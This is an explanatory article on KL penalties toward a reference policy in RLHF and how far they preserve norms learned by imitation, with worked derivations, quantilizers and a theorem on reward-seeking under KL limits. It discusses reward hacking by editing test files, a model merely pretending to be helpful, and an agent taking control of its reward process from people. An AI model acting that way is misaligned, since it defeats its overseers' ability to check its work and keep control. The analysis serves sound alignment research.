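# KL Regularization Toward a Reference Policy as a Way to Preserve Imitated Norms

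## The KL penalty, the reference policy and imitated norms

KL regularization toward a reference policy is a technique for training language models with reinforcement learning. The developer keeps a frozen copy of an earlier version of the model as the reference policy and subtracts a penalty from the reward. The penalty grows as the trained model's behavior departs from the copy's, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard quantity in information theory for comparing two probability distributions.

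Developers adopted the KL penalty mainly to protect training against flaws in the reward. But because the frozen copy learned its behavior by imitating people, penalizing departures from it also penalizes departures from the habits of conduct it learned from human text and demonstrations, including habits the reward never measures. How far developers can rely on this side effect is an open question.

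### The stages of training

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, most of it from the internet. The resulting base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example. The base model Llama 3.1 405B was given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answered the same prompt in two sentences.

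Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the imitation on a narrower set of examples. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, its instruction-following version of GPT-3. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and trained GPT-3 to reproduce their answers to about 13,000 prompts.

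Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) comes next. The contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and a separate network, the reward model, learned to predict which response they would prefer. The language model then wrote responses to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored those responses, and the training algorithm made high-scoring ones more likely.

Reasoning RL, also called RLVR, replaces the reward model with a program that checks whether a mathematical answer is correct or whether code passes its tests. Lambert describes this as the newest kind of post-training, and many recipes for it omit the KL penalty.

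Pretraining and SFT train the model to imitate what people wrote, while RLHF and reasoning RL train it to produce whatever scores well. Unless the developer adds something to the later stages, they do nothing to preserve conduct that the model learned from people but that doesn't affect the score.

### Policy, reference policy and KL divergence

A policy is a rule that gives each possible response a probability. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) explains that a language model can be treated as a policy at two levels. It gives a probability to each next token, given the text so far, and to each whole completion, given the prompt. The probability of a completion is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The reference policy is the frozen model that the penalty measures distance from.

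The KL divergence of a policy from its reference is an average log-ratio. For each response, take the probability under the policy, divide it by the probability under the reference, and take the natural logarithm. Then average these values, weighting each by the probability under the policy:

KL(policy‖reference) = Σ policy(y) × log [policy(y) / reference(y)]

The unit is the nat. Suppose a user asks a question in French and only three replies are possible.

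| Reply | Reference | Policy after some training | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer in French | 0.70 | 0.50 | −0.336 |
| Short answer in French | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.693 |
| Full answer in English | 0.10 | 0.40 | +1.386 |

The divergence is 0.50 × (−0.336) + 0.10 × (−0.693) + 0.40 × 1.386, or about 0.317 nats. The only positive term comes from the English answer, which the policy now gives four times as often as the reference did.

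Swapping the two distributions changes the result. The forward divergence, KL(reference‖policy), is about 0.236 nats here, but the two directions can differ much more. If a different policy drops the short French answer and scales up the reference's other two probabilities in proportion, to 0.875 and 0.125, its reverse divergence is only 0.223 nats, while its forward divergence is infinite. Lambert shows in *Lecture 10*, a 2026 lecture on regularization, that supervised fine-tuning minimizes a forward KL, from the data to the model. The RLHF penalty uses the reverse direction, so it penalizes the policy for giving replies that the reference seldom gave. When the policy drops a reply, the penalty depends only on which replies replace it.

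### The objective and its per-token form

With the penalty included, reinforcement learning maximizes

average reward − β × KL(policy‖reference)

over the prompts in training. The coefficient β sets the price of one nat in units of reward. In the French example, let the reward model give 0.5 to the full French answer, 0 to the short one and 1 to the English one. The reference then earns 0.45 on average and the trained policy 0.65, a gain of 0.20. At β = 0.02 the penalty takes back about 0.006 of that gain, so the drift into English pays. At β = 1 the penalty is 0.317 and the drift makes the total worse. The two sides balance at a β of roughly 0.63. The best possible policy at any β has a closed form, in which the reference's probabilities are tilted exponentially toward reward.

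A value of β is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the reward. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues rescaled their reward model to have mean 0 and variance 1 on samples from the starting model, so β was the penalty per nat of KL divergence, measured in standard deviations of reward.

No one can sum over all possible replies of a real model, so training estimates the divergence from samples. The probability of a completion is a product of token probabilities, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. The log-ratio for a completion therefore splits into one term per token:

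penalty at token t = β × [log policy(token t | text so far) − log reference(token t | text so far)]

If the policy gives the three tokens of a reply probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and the reference gives them 0.9, 0.4 and 0.5, only the middle token adds to the penalty. The penalty for the whole reply is therefore β × log(0.8/0.4), or about 0.693β. Sample code in Lambert's lecture follows the same steps. It generates text with the policy, scores the same tokens under both models, sums each model's log-probabilities and subtracts the reference's total from the policy's. Averaged over many samples, this difference approaches the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over completions.

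A single sample can have a negative penalty, although the average penalty can't fall below zero. The short French answer above, for example, would add 0.693β to the policy's reward because the reference produces it more often than the policy does.

In InstructGPT, the reward model gave each complete response a single score, while the KL penalty applied at each token. The training algorithm can therefore locate where in a response the policy departs from the reference.

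The penalty also has two effects, because the negative KL divergence is the sum of two terms. The first is the policy's entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability, and it discourages collapse onto one reply. The second is the average log-probability that the reference assigns to the policy's outputs, and it favors replies that are likely under the reference.

### Where the penalty came from and why

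KL control is a branch of control theory in which an agent maximizes reward while minimizing deviation from a prior policy. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied it to neural networks that generate sequences. They trained a small recurrent network to predict the next note in melodies from 30,000 songs, froze a copy to serve as the prior policy, and then used reinforcement learning to reward the network for following rules of music theory. They used KL control because they considered their handwritten rules an incomplete measure of a good melody, and they wanted the network to keep what it had learned from real songs and produce varied output.

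The method largely worked. Excessively repeated segments accounted for 63.3% of the original network's notes, but almost none of the notes from the three variants of the method. A network trained with the music rewards but no frozen copy ended up playing notes that were about as probable under the original network as a random choice among its 38 options, while the three variants stayed closer to the original.

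The same experiment also shows that a policy can stay close to its reference on average and still break a regularity that the reference followed almost without exception. Only 0.1% of the original network's notes were out of key. Two variants kept that figure at 1% or below, but in the third it rose to 28.7%, even though the reward favored staying in key. The original network nevertheless assigned the third variant's melodies the highest average probability. This result carries limited weight for language models because the network was small, the rewards were simple, and the researchers also found this variant's melodies the least pleasing of the three.

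Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty when fine-tuning a pretrained 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 against a reward model built from human comparisons. They gave three reasons for it. First, the penalty acts as an entropy bonus. Second, it keeps the policy within the range where the reward model is valid, since the reward model was trained on samples from the starting model. Third, in tasks where the policy continued a passage of fiction in a certain style, the penalty was part of the definition of the task, because the labelers judged style and the researchers relied on the KL term to keep the text coherent and on topic. When they removed the penalty, the policy produced strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

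They also found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. So for some experiments they set a target divergence and adjusted β during training to reach it. At each step a controller computed the relative error, (measured KL − target KL) / target KL, clipped it to between −0.2 and 0.2, and multiplied β by 1 plus a tenth of that error. With a target of 10 nats and a measured value of 11, β rises by 1%. At 12 nats or more it rises by 2%, the maximum for one step. If the divergence is below the target, β shrinks. The targets were 10 nats for positive sentiment and 6 nats for vivid description. A developer who works this way chooses a KL budget, the total divergence allowed from the reference policy, and the controller sets the penalty per nat. Lambert reports that later practice returned to a small fixed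 β, and that many reasoning recipes use no KL penalty.

In the same project, a bug flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, so that training optimized the policy for negative sentiment while still keeping it close to natural language. Labelers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations, so the policy learned to write only those, however innocent the opening. The text stayed fluent. The penalty had preserved the reference policy's grammar but not its tendency to continue an innocent opening in an ordinary way, because the reward strongly favored explicit text but did not favor ungrammatical text.

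Later RLHF work gave a narrower account of the penalty's purpose. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) says the penalty encourages exploration through entropy and keeps outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. Ouyang and colleagues give only one purpose, which is to mitigate over-optimization of the reward model, where a higher score no longer means a better response. They used β = 0.02. When they varied it, human ratings were poor at both 0 and 2 and best at about 0.01 to 0.02. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a critical survey, also describes the penalty as a way to keep the policy from exploiting an imperfect reward model and drifting into nonsensical text.

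The wish to keep learned behavior for its own sake is clearest in the early work on melodies and fiction. InstructGPT's developers tuned β for the quality that labelers perceived, and nobody in this line of work chose β by measuring whether a particular norm survived.

### Imitated norms and rule-like dispositions

An imitated norm is a regularity of conduct that a model acquired by predicting or copying human behavior, whether or not the reward supports it. Three examples differ in where the regularity comes from:

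- Refusing a request. Some people decline to help with certain things, and demonstrations for SFT can contain many such refusals. A reward for helpfulness may give refusals no credit.
- Answering in the user's language. In ordinary text a reply usually follows the language of the question. A program that checks only the final number in a mathematics problem is indifferent to it.
- Not tampering with a test. A programmer whose code fails a test normally repairs the code. If the reward is simply that the tests pass, editing the test file earns as much as repairing the code, and often with less work.

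A rule-like disposition is stronger than a regularity. It is a tendency to do or avoid something almost without exception, even when an exception would be advantageous. A model that answers French questions in French nine times out of ten has acquired a norm by imitation, but not a rule-like disposition. A model that never edits the test file in many thousands of attempts, even when editing it is the only way to pass, does have one. The difference matters most for conduct where a single exception is enough to cause harm.

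Imitation can transmit norms because a faithful imitator copies steps that serve no visible purpose along with those that do. Psychologists call this over-imitation in children. In an experiment that Ben Kenward published in 2012, 48 children aged three and five watched an adult perform practical tasks that included a plainly unnecessary action. When a puppet then left the action out, most of the children protested without prompting, some of them by saying what one ought to do. They protested even after the puppet had reached the goal, which is evidence that they had not simply mistaken the action for a cause of the result. In 2008, Hannes Rakoczy, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello had reported that two- and three-year-olds who had learned a simple game objected to or corrected a puppet that played it wrongly, and did so less when the same movement was not a mistake in context. Pretraining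 resembles over-imitation in one respect, because its loss penalizes every departure from what people wrote, useful or not, and so trains the model to reproduce customs as well as methods. The resemblance does not extend to the children's protests, because a model trained on next-token prediction learns how often people follow a rule, but learns that the rule is binding only to the extent that the text also contains people's objections to violations.

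### What a reference holds

The penalty pulls the policy toward whatever the reference does, including its errors. In the melody experiment, samples from one variant still contained runs of repeated notes. Jaques and colleagues thought this was probably because that variant mixes the frozen network's probabilities directly into the policy, and the frozen network strongly favored repetition.

The summarization experiments of Ziegler and colleagues give a fuller example, because they started reinforcement learning from two different models. When training started from the pretrained model, the policy learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which made up 71% of its sentences on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. When it started from a model that had first imitated human-written summaries, the figures were 6% and 30%. The human habit of paraphrasing largely survived the same kind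 of reward, although the labelers did not ask for it. The inaccuracy that came with paraphrasing also largely survived. In a check of 30 summaries of each type on Reddit posts, 26 of the copying model's summaries were accurate, compared with 11 of the paraphrasing model's and 8 from the model trained only on human summaries. Comparing the two starting models cannot separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of the starting weights, since both changed together.

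A developer who chooses a reference is therefore also choosing which conduct to preserve. According to the chapter on regularization in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the reference is most often the instruction-tuned model, though it can be an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning. A pretrained reference assigns probability to the whole range of what people write, including rude and careless text. A supervised reference has a much narrower set of habits, selected by its demonstrations, and may have lost some of the base model's.

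Ouyang and colleagues told InstructGPT's labelers to put helpfulness to the user first during training, and the finished models followed most instructions even when doing so could cause harm. If the supervised model rarely refuses, a KL penalty toward it has little refusal to preserve. They also noticed that the largest model often answered in English when the instruction was in another language. Over 96% of their data was in English. They did not measure how often this happened or at which stage of training it began. The penalty was too weak to prevent the habit if reinforcement learning introduced it, but helped preserve the habit if it came from supervised fine-tuning.

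Using the pretrained model as the reference does not automatically restore what fine-tuning removed. RLHF had lowered InstructGPT's scores on two reading-comprehension datasets. For the smallest model, the InstructGPT paper tried pretrained GPT-3 as the reference and raised β as high as 2.0, a hundred times its usual value. The scores did not recover fully, and the reward fell sharply. Those tests measured an ability rather than a norm, but the mechanism is the same. The penalty acts only on the prompts used in reinforcement learning, so it does not directly affect conduct that those prompts never elicit.

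## What the mathematics implies for rare, forbidden acts

The penalized objective has an exact solution, from which one can calculate how much extra reward makes a policy do something its reference almost never does. The amount grows only with the logarithm of the act's rarity, so at the usual values of β a modest reward can make the policy regularly break a rule that the reference breaks once in a million responses.

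### The optimal policy

For a given prompt, the policy with the highest average reward after the penalty is

optimal(y) = reference(y) × exp(reward(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is the sum of reference(y) × exp(reward(y)/β) over all possible replies, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, derives the formula with a Lagrange multiplier, the standard tool for maximizing under a constraint. A shorter proof appears in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026). Solving the formula for the reward gives

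reward(y) = β × log[optimal(y)/reference(y)] + β × log Z

Substituting this into the objective cancels the reference and leaves

β × log Z − β × KL(policy‖optimal)

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is zero for the optimal policy and negative for every other, so the optimum is unique. Any other policy falls short of the optimum by β times its divergence from the optimal policy.

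In the earlier example of a question asked in French, the formula gives these probabilities:

| Reply | Reward | Reference | Optimal, β = 1 | Optimal, β = 0.25 | Optimal, β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer in French | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.710 | 0.477 | about 1 in 10 billion |
| Short answer in French | 0 | 0.20 | 0.123 | 0.018 | effectively 0 |
| Full answer in English | 1 | 0.10 | 0.167 | 0.504 | nearly 1 |

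A large β keeps the policy near the reference, and a small one concentrates it on the best-paid reply.

The formula also provides the best argument for using the penalty to preserve norms. Two replies that earn the same reward keep the relative probabilities they had in the reference, whatever the value of β. If a program rewards only the final number in a mathematics problem, and the reference writes its correct solutions in French nine times as often as in English, the optimal policy does the same. Without the penalty, the objective would not favor French over English.

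### The reference as a Bayesian prior

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as an instance of Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of new evidence and rescales the result. The reference policy is the prior. The evidence is the assumption that the response is good by the standard of the reward, and its likelihood is exp(reward/β).

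Their derivation assumes that the reward is never above zero, so exp(reward) lies between 0 and 1 and can serve as a probability. If the reward is the log of the probability that a text is inoffensive, then at β = 1 the optimal policy is the reference distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive. Training approximates this posterior by variational inference, which searches for the closest distribution the network can represent.

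A smaller β gives the same evidence more weight. Dividing the reward by 0.02 raises the likelihood to the 50th power, as though 50 independent judges had each given the same verdict. If one response has a 99% chance of being inoffensive and another has a 90% chance, the likelihood ratio between them is 1.1 at β = 1 and about 117 at β = 0.02. At such small values of β, even small differences in reward become strong evidence, which can outweigh the prior.

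Korbak and colleagues wanted to explain why the penalty works. They point out that reward maximization alone favors a policy that always gives the single best-scoring response, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. They credit the success of penalized training to the divergence term, because some methods that minimize a divergence without using reinforcement learning do about as well. They acknowledge that their account offers little guidance on settings such as β.

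The Bayesian reading is exact when the model's own choices determine the outcome, as when it writes a reply. When an agent acts in an environment, the outcome also depends on chance. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the exact posterior then changes the odds of the chance events too, so an agent following it is risk-seeking and acts as if it could count on good luck. The penalized optimum keeps the true odds, so it only approximates that posterior.

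### The conditioning hypothesis

Given a prompt, a pretrained model predicts what would follow if that text had appeared, so the prompt conditions its prediction. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) propose that RLHF may do something similar. Under their "RLHF conditioning hypothesis", the trained model is still a predictor, and the reward determines what its predictions are conditioned on. For instance, if the reward is 1 when a cat is in the camera frame and 0 otherwise, maximizing reward amounts to conditioning on a cat being in the frame. The alternative is that training produces an agent that pursues reward or some other goal.

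A model that predicts a helpful person would also predict that person's other habits and norms, including those that no reward measures. An agent that pursues reward would keep them only where they did not reduce its reward.

Hubinger and colleagues call the hypothesis "plausible, but uncertain". Korbak and colleagues support it by showing that the optimum under a KL penalty is a conditioned version of the reference policy. But that result describes the end point of ideal training, and Hubinger and colleagues consider it only suggestive of what happens in practice. A pretrained model needs some machinery for modeling the pursuit of goals in order to predict people, and they worry that reinforcement learning could repurpose this machinery to choose the model's own outputs. They think a KL penalty might help by forcing the model to remain capable of general prediction.

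Even if the hypothesis is true, developers may not know which condition they have imposed. A reward for helpfulness is consistent with both "this is a very helpful AI" and "this is an AI pretending to be helpful". Those two AIs would behave the same way in training but may behave differently elsewhere.

Hubinger and colleagues also point to mode collapse, in which a fine-tuned model settles on one high-scoring way of responding and neglects others that are equally good. Under the formula, this should not happen. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers an explanation for the case where rewards are 0 or 1. At a very small β, the optimal policy is close to the reference restricted to correct answers. A network that writes one token at a time can easily learn to give a single correct answer, but it is hard for it to reproduce all the correct answers in the right proportions,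 so training tends toward the single answer. This is a qualitative prediction. If it is right, French and English solutions that earn equal reward may not keep their ratio in a real model, as they do in the formula.

### Zero and nearly zero

If the reference policy gives an act a probability of exactly zero, the optimal policy does too, because it multiplies the reference probability by a finite number. Giving the act any probability would incur an infinite KL penalty. If the reference had zero probability of breaking a rule, the optimal policy would therefore never break it, however large the finite reward for doing so.

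Language models almost never assign a token a probability of exactly zero. The network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, exponentiates each score, and divides each result by the sum of all the exponentials. The exponential of a finite number is always positive, so a probability is exactly zero only when software blocks the token or rounds a very small number down.

Imitation training also discourages the model from assigning zero probability. The loss on each token of human text is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives it, which, as Lambert explains, grows without bound as that probability approaches zero. The model therefore has to leave some probability for anything people might write. The pressure against text that nobody would write is weaker, and Hubinger and colleagues observe that pretrained models do produce some. So a small probability for a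 forbidden act may be an error in the reference policy rather than a measure of how often people do it.

Any particular long response, however ordinary, has what Zhao calls an "astronomically small" probability. A response of 300 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a probability of about 1 in 10^90. An act such as editing a test file covers many possible responses, and its probability, written p in the calculations below, is the sum of their probabilities.

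Experiments on reasoning RL suggest that training mostly reweights what the base model can already do. In six comparisons of models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, *The Invisible Leash* (2025) found that the trained models could still solve about 93% to 99% of the questions their base models could solve, and few new ones. But the reweighting was sometimes large. On hard graph-coloring problems, ProRL answered 96% of questions correctly on the first attempt, compared with 12% for its base model. These experiments measured correct answers, which the reward favors, but a forbidden act that the reward happens to favor could become more likely in the same way.

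### The break-even point

Dividing the optimal probability of one act by that of another cancels Z. Taking logarithms gives

log[optimal(A)/optimal(B)] = log[reference(A)/reference(B)] + [reward(A) − reward(B)]/β

Let A be a forbidden act with reference probability p, and B everything else the model might do, with probability 1 − p. Assume for simplicity that every response within A earns the same reward, and likewise within B. The two become equally likely when

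reward advantage of A = β × ln[(1 − p)/p]

If the reference policy breaks a rule with probability p and the KL penalty has weight β, the optimal policy breaks the rule more often than it keeps it once the extra reward for breaking it passes a threshold. For small p, that threshold is almost exactly β × ln(1/p).

For p = 1 in a million, ln(1/p) is about 13.8, so the break-even advantage is 0.69 at β = 0.05 and 0.28 at β = 0.02. Lambert gives 0.05 as the current setting in the training library open-instruct, and InstructGPT used 0.02. If the reward has a standard deviation of 1, as in Ziegler and colleagues, 0.28 is only about a quarter of the ordinary spread between responses.

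| Reward advantage of the forbidden act | Its optimal probability at β = 0.05 | At β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
| 0.1 | 0.0007% | 0.015% |
| 0.2 | 0.005% | 2.2% |
| 0.3 | 0.04% | 77% |
| 0.5 | 2.2% | over 99.99% |
| 0.7 | 55% | over 99.99% |
| 1.0 | 99.8% | over 99.99% |

The odds of the act rise abruptly with its reward, multiplying by ten for each additional 0.046 of reward at β = 0.02. If a stricter reference made the act a thousand times rarer, at one in a billion, the break-even advantage would rise by only half, from 0.69 to 1.04 at β = 0.05 and from 0.28 to 0.41 at β = 0.02.

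How much the optimal policy favors a forbidden act depends on how much more reward the act earns than permitted responses do. Suppose that passing a set of tests earns 1 and failing earns 0, and that the reference policy edits the test file in one response in a million. If it also solves the problem honestly in one response in a hundred, both kinds of response earn 1, so the optimal policy keeps their ratio and solves the problem honestly 10,000 times for every time it edits the file. If the reference policy never solves the problem honestly, editing the file earns one point more than any other response, and at β = 0.05 the optimal policy does it 99.8% of the time.

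Real training may not reach this optimum, because reinforcement learning can directly reinforce only the responses it samples. An act with a constant probability of one in a million has less than a 10% chance of appearing in 100,000 sampled responses. This limited sampling gives some protection, but it would do so even without the penalty. The protection also weakens as training runs get longer, or if training on easier prompts makes the act more common.

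*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that penalizing the forward divergence, KL(reference‖policy), still leaves a finite reward advantage beyond which the highest-reward strategy takes nearly all the probability. For a very rare act, the break-even point is about 2β however small p is, according to the equations in that proof. At β = 0.05 that is 0.10, compared with 0.69 under the usual penalty. The forward divergence weights each act by how often the reference does it, so a forbidden act's rarity does almost nothing to prevent it. The forward penalty does protect common acts from disappearing. At an advantage of 1, they keep about 5% of the probability, compared with 0.2% under the usual penalty.

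### Small rises cost little

Long before an act becomes the likelier choice, it can become common enough to matter. Suppose the policy raises a forbidden act from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 and scales everything else down in proportion. The divergence is

0.01 × ln(0.01/0.0001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.9999) ≈ 0.046 − 0.010 = 0.036 nats

The log-ratio for the act is large, about 4.6, but its weight in the average is only 0.01. At β = 0.05, the KL penalty for the whole change is 0.0018 in reward. If the act's probability starts at one in a million instead, raising it to 1 in 100 produces a KL divergence of only 0.082 nats.

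This hundredfold increase in violations would use less than 1% of either the 6-nat or the 10-nat budget that Ziegler and colleagues set. A developer who watches only the total divergence during training would be unlikely to notice the increase among harmless changes in wording and length.

Averaging the divergence over prompts hides even more. Suppose that only one prompt in a thousand offers an opportunity for the forbidden act, and that on those prompts the policy's probability of committing it rises from one in a million to certainty. The divergence is 13.8 nats on those prompts, but only 0.014 nats when averaged over all prompts.

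### Quantilizers

A quantilizer combines reward with imitation in a different way, one that limits how much more likely each act can become. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it in a paper for a 2016 workshop. The quantilizer ranks the available acts by expected reward, keeps the top fraction q, measured by probability under a base distribution, and samples from those acts in proportion to their base probabilities. The base distribution corresponds to the reference policy. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, suggests weighting actions by how likely a human is to perform them.

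In the French example, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 samples from the highest-reward half of the reference distribution. The English answer has the highest reward and makes up 0.10 of that 0.50, and full French answers make up the other 0.40, so the quantilizer answers in English 20% of the time. Giving the English answer a reward of 1,000 would not change this, because a quantilizer uses only the ranking of the rewards.

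A q-quantilizer can make an act at most 1/q times as likely as it was under the reference policy, a bound that *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) sets out formally. A 1% quantilizer can therefore raise an act's probability from 1 in 1,000,000 to at most 1 in 10,000.

A KL limit is much more permissive than a quantilizer with the same maximum divergence. A 1% quantilizer has a divergence of at most ln(100), or about 4.6 nats. A policy constrained only by a KL limit of 4.6 nats can raise the probability of an act from one in a million to about 38%, because all of the allowed divergence can go toward that act. If each occurrence does a million units of harm, the average harm per response is one unit under the reference policy, at most 100 under the quantilizer, and up to about 380,000 under the KL-limited policy.

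Taylor proved a corresponding guarantee for quantilizers, whose expected harm, of any kind the reward fails to measure, is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. She also proved that quantilization is optimal among strategies that limit expected harm in this way. The developer does not have to know what the harm is, only that the base distribution seldom causes it. Carey shows that the guarantee also needs an upper limit on how beneficial the unmeasured effects can be, since otherwise large benefits could offset large harms in the base distribution's average.

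If the reward is bounded, the KL-penalized optimum also limits how much more likely an act can become, but the limit is usually too loose to help. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, no act can become more than exp(1/β) times as likely as it was under the reference policy. At β = 0.05, that is a factor of about 485 million. A 1% quantilizer limits the factor to 100, and matching that would take a β of about 0.22, eleven times InstructGPT's value. Hubinger and colleagues recommend bounded rewards partly because they limit how far training can move the policy from the pretrained distribution.

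According to MIRI's announcement, quantilizers depend heavily on the choice of base distribution and do poorly in repeated games. The cap also multiplies across choices, so two successive choices, each quantilized at 1%, can make a particular pair of acts 10,000 times as likely as under the base distribution. Even a low cap still allows violations. If each use has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a violation, at least one is more likely than not within 10,000 uses.

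The experimental support is also thin. Carey tested the idea on three simulated tasks with misleading rewards, such as one that rewarded a one-legged robot for leaning forward when the true objective was to hop along. In all three tasks, the quantilizers, which imitated only the top-scoring human demonstrations, did better on the true objective than agents trained to maximize the misleading reward. They clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, and there only at q = 0.01. In the one task where the theoretical guarantee applied, a pinball game, they did somewhat worse than imitation.

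A quantilizer amounts to a generative model conditioned on a high reward, and *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes sampling from a suitably conditioned model as a natural way to build one. Training a network to behave like a quantilizer is harder. A proponent of risk-averse AI called this an open problem in a reply to a reader of the research organization Forethought's newsletter.

### Rules under an average-based penalty

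The KL penalty depends only on probabilities, so it treats a change of greeting and a breach of a serious prohibition the same if their probabilities change by the same amounts. If a norm has no effect on the reward, a weak penalty is enough to preserve it, at least in the ideal solution. If following a rule sometimes lowers the reward, the penalty protects the rule only while the advantage of breaking it is below the break-even point, and even then violations become more frequent. Apart from the loose cap for bounded rewards, the penalty sets no maximum on how often the policy breaks a particular rule, so a single large error in the reward can outweigh the reference altogether.

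The break-even point rises in proportion to β. If an act has a reference probability of one in a million and an advantage of 1, β must be at least 0.072 to keep the act from passing that point, and about 0.22 to keep its probability below 1 in 10,000. The same β also restrains every useful change training is meant to produce.

Korbak and colleagues describe another way to impose a rule. For a chatbot that must never curse, they multiply the reference policy's probability of each text by 0 if it contains a curse and by 1 otherwise. This rules out cursing completely and preserves the relative probabilities of all other texts. A finite negative reward can't do this, since it only multiplies the probability of cursing by a small positive number. The simplest implementation is a filter that discards unacceptable responses and samples again. But someone has to write the rule and build a program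 that recognizes violations, whereas the KL penalty applies to every regularity in the reference, including those nobody has listed.

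## Unfamiliar situations, where the reference only guesses at human conduct

The calculations for rare acts took the reference policy's probabilities as given, but the policy only estimates human conduct from examples. In a situation unlike any of those examples, its estimates are only guesses, and it may give some probability to acts that people would never commit. Reinforcement learning can then make those acts common with only a small increase in KL divergence.

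*RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves a theorem that formalizes this worry and tests part of the argument on a language model. A peer-reviewed version appeared under the same title (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025).

### Closeness to the imitator and closeness to people

The trusted demonstrator is the person or group whose actions supplied the data, and whom the developer trusts at least to avoid certain bad outcomes. The imitator is a model trained to predict the demonstrator, and it serves as the reference policy. The developer wants the trained policy to stay close to the demonstrator, but the KL penalty keeps it close to the imitator.

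A two-line proof shows that the first does not imply the second. Suppose the demonstrator never commits a certain act, the imitator gives it a probability of 1 in 200, and the trained policy copies the imitator exactly. Then:

- KL(policy‖imitator) is 0.
- KL(demonstrator‖imitator) is ln(1/0.995), or about 0.005 nats.
- KL(policy‖demonstrator) is infinite, because the policy sometimes does what the demonstrator never does.

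The same construction works however small the first two divergences have to be.

Imitation training reduces the forward divergence, KL(demonstrator‖imitator), which rises very little when the imitator gives a small probability to things the demonstrator never does. In the example, the error adds only 0.005 nats per choice. A policy that commits the act every time diverges from the imitator by ln(200), or 5.3 nats, which is within both of the KL budgets that Ziegler and colleagues used.

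### Simple conduct in a new situation

The theorem is about an ideal imitator that uses Solomonoff induction, a form of Bayesian prediction in which every program that outputs predictions is a hypothesis. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 2^−n, so shorter programs start with more. Programs that predict the data badly lose weight, and the imitator's prediction is the weighted average of all the programs' predictions.

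Now suppose that something happens for the first time in the agent's history, and that a short program can describe it. Cohen and colleagues show that a policy earning almost the maximum reward then lies at a limited KL divergence from the imitator. The proof has five steps:

1. Take any program that predicts human actions. Write a variant that makes the same predictions until the new event happens, and from then on acts to earn nearly maximal reward.
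2. The variant needs extra code to describe the event, the reward and the target level of reward, and to search for a policy that reaches the target. If this code takes Δ bits, the variant's starting weight is at least 2^−Δ times the original's.
3. Until the event happens, both programs predict the same actions. The data favor neither, so the ratio of their weights does not change.
4. Every program has such a variant. When the event happens, at least 2^−Δ of the imitator's total weight therefore predicts reward-seeking.
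5. The imitator gives any sequence of reward-seeking actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it. The divergence is therefore at most Δ × ln 2, or about 0.69 nats per bit of extra code. (The theorem's own statement has a looser constant.)

This limit covers all later actions, however many there are. If a short program can generate the policy, most of its KL divergence comes from the switch, because the imitator's surviving hypotheses then predict that the same behavior will continue. The policy can also copy the imitator until the event happens, which leaves its whole KL budget still available at that point.

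Cohen and colleagues do not estimate Δ for a real system. If Δ were 100 bits, the limit would be 69 nats over the agent's lifetime. A policy allowed an average of 0.01 nats per token could reach that limit in about 6,900 tokens.

The limit does not depend on how the demonstrators behaved before the event, so it holds even if none of them would ever have acted to maximize the reward. Whether the result is dangerous depends on the reward. Cohen and colleagues consider a real-world agent that can permanently secure near-maximal reward only by taking control of the reward process away from people. If the reward had no such flaw, reaching its maximum would do no harm.

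The paper also examines total variation distance, which is the most that two policies can differ in the probability they give to any set of outcomes. Under a cap on this distance, only reward-maximizing actions gain probability, even when the reference copies the demonstrator perfectly. A KL limit at least prevents the policy from taking actions that have zero probability under the reference. The paper does not conclude that developers should replace KL with another measure of distance.

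### Why more imitation data helps slowly

More demonstrations bring the imitator closer to the people it copies, but in the theorem they do little to make a larger KL budget safe. They help only because events that have already happened are no longer new, so the simplest new event takes a longer description and Δ grows. Cohen and colleagues prove that Δ grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, including the logarithm of the logarithm of time.

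The proof uses a simple event, the arrival of a particular time step. After a million steps, most later step numbers take many digits to write, but some, such as 10^9 and 10^100, have short descriptions. However long the agent has run, there is always a later time step with a short description.

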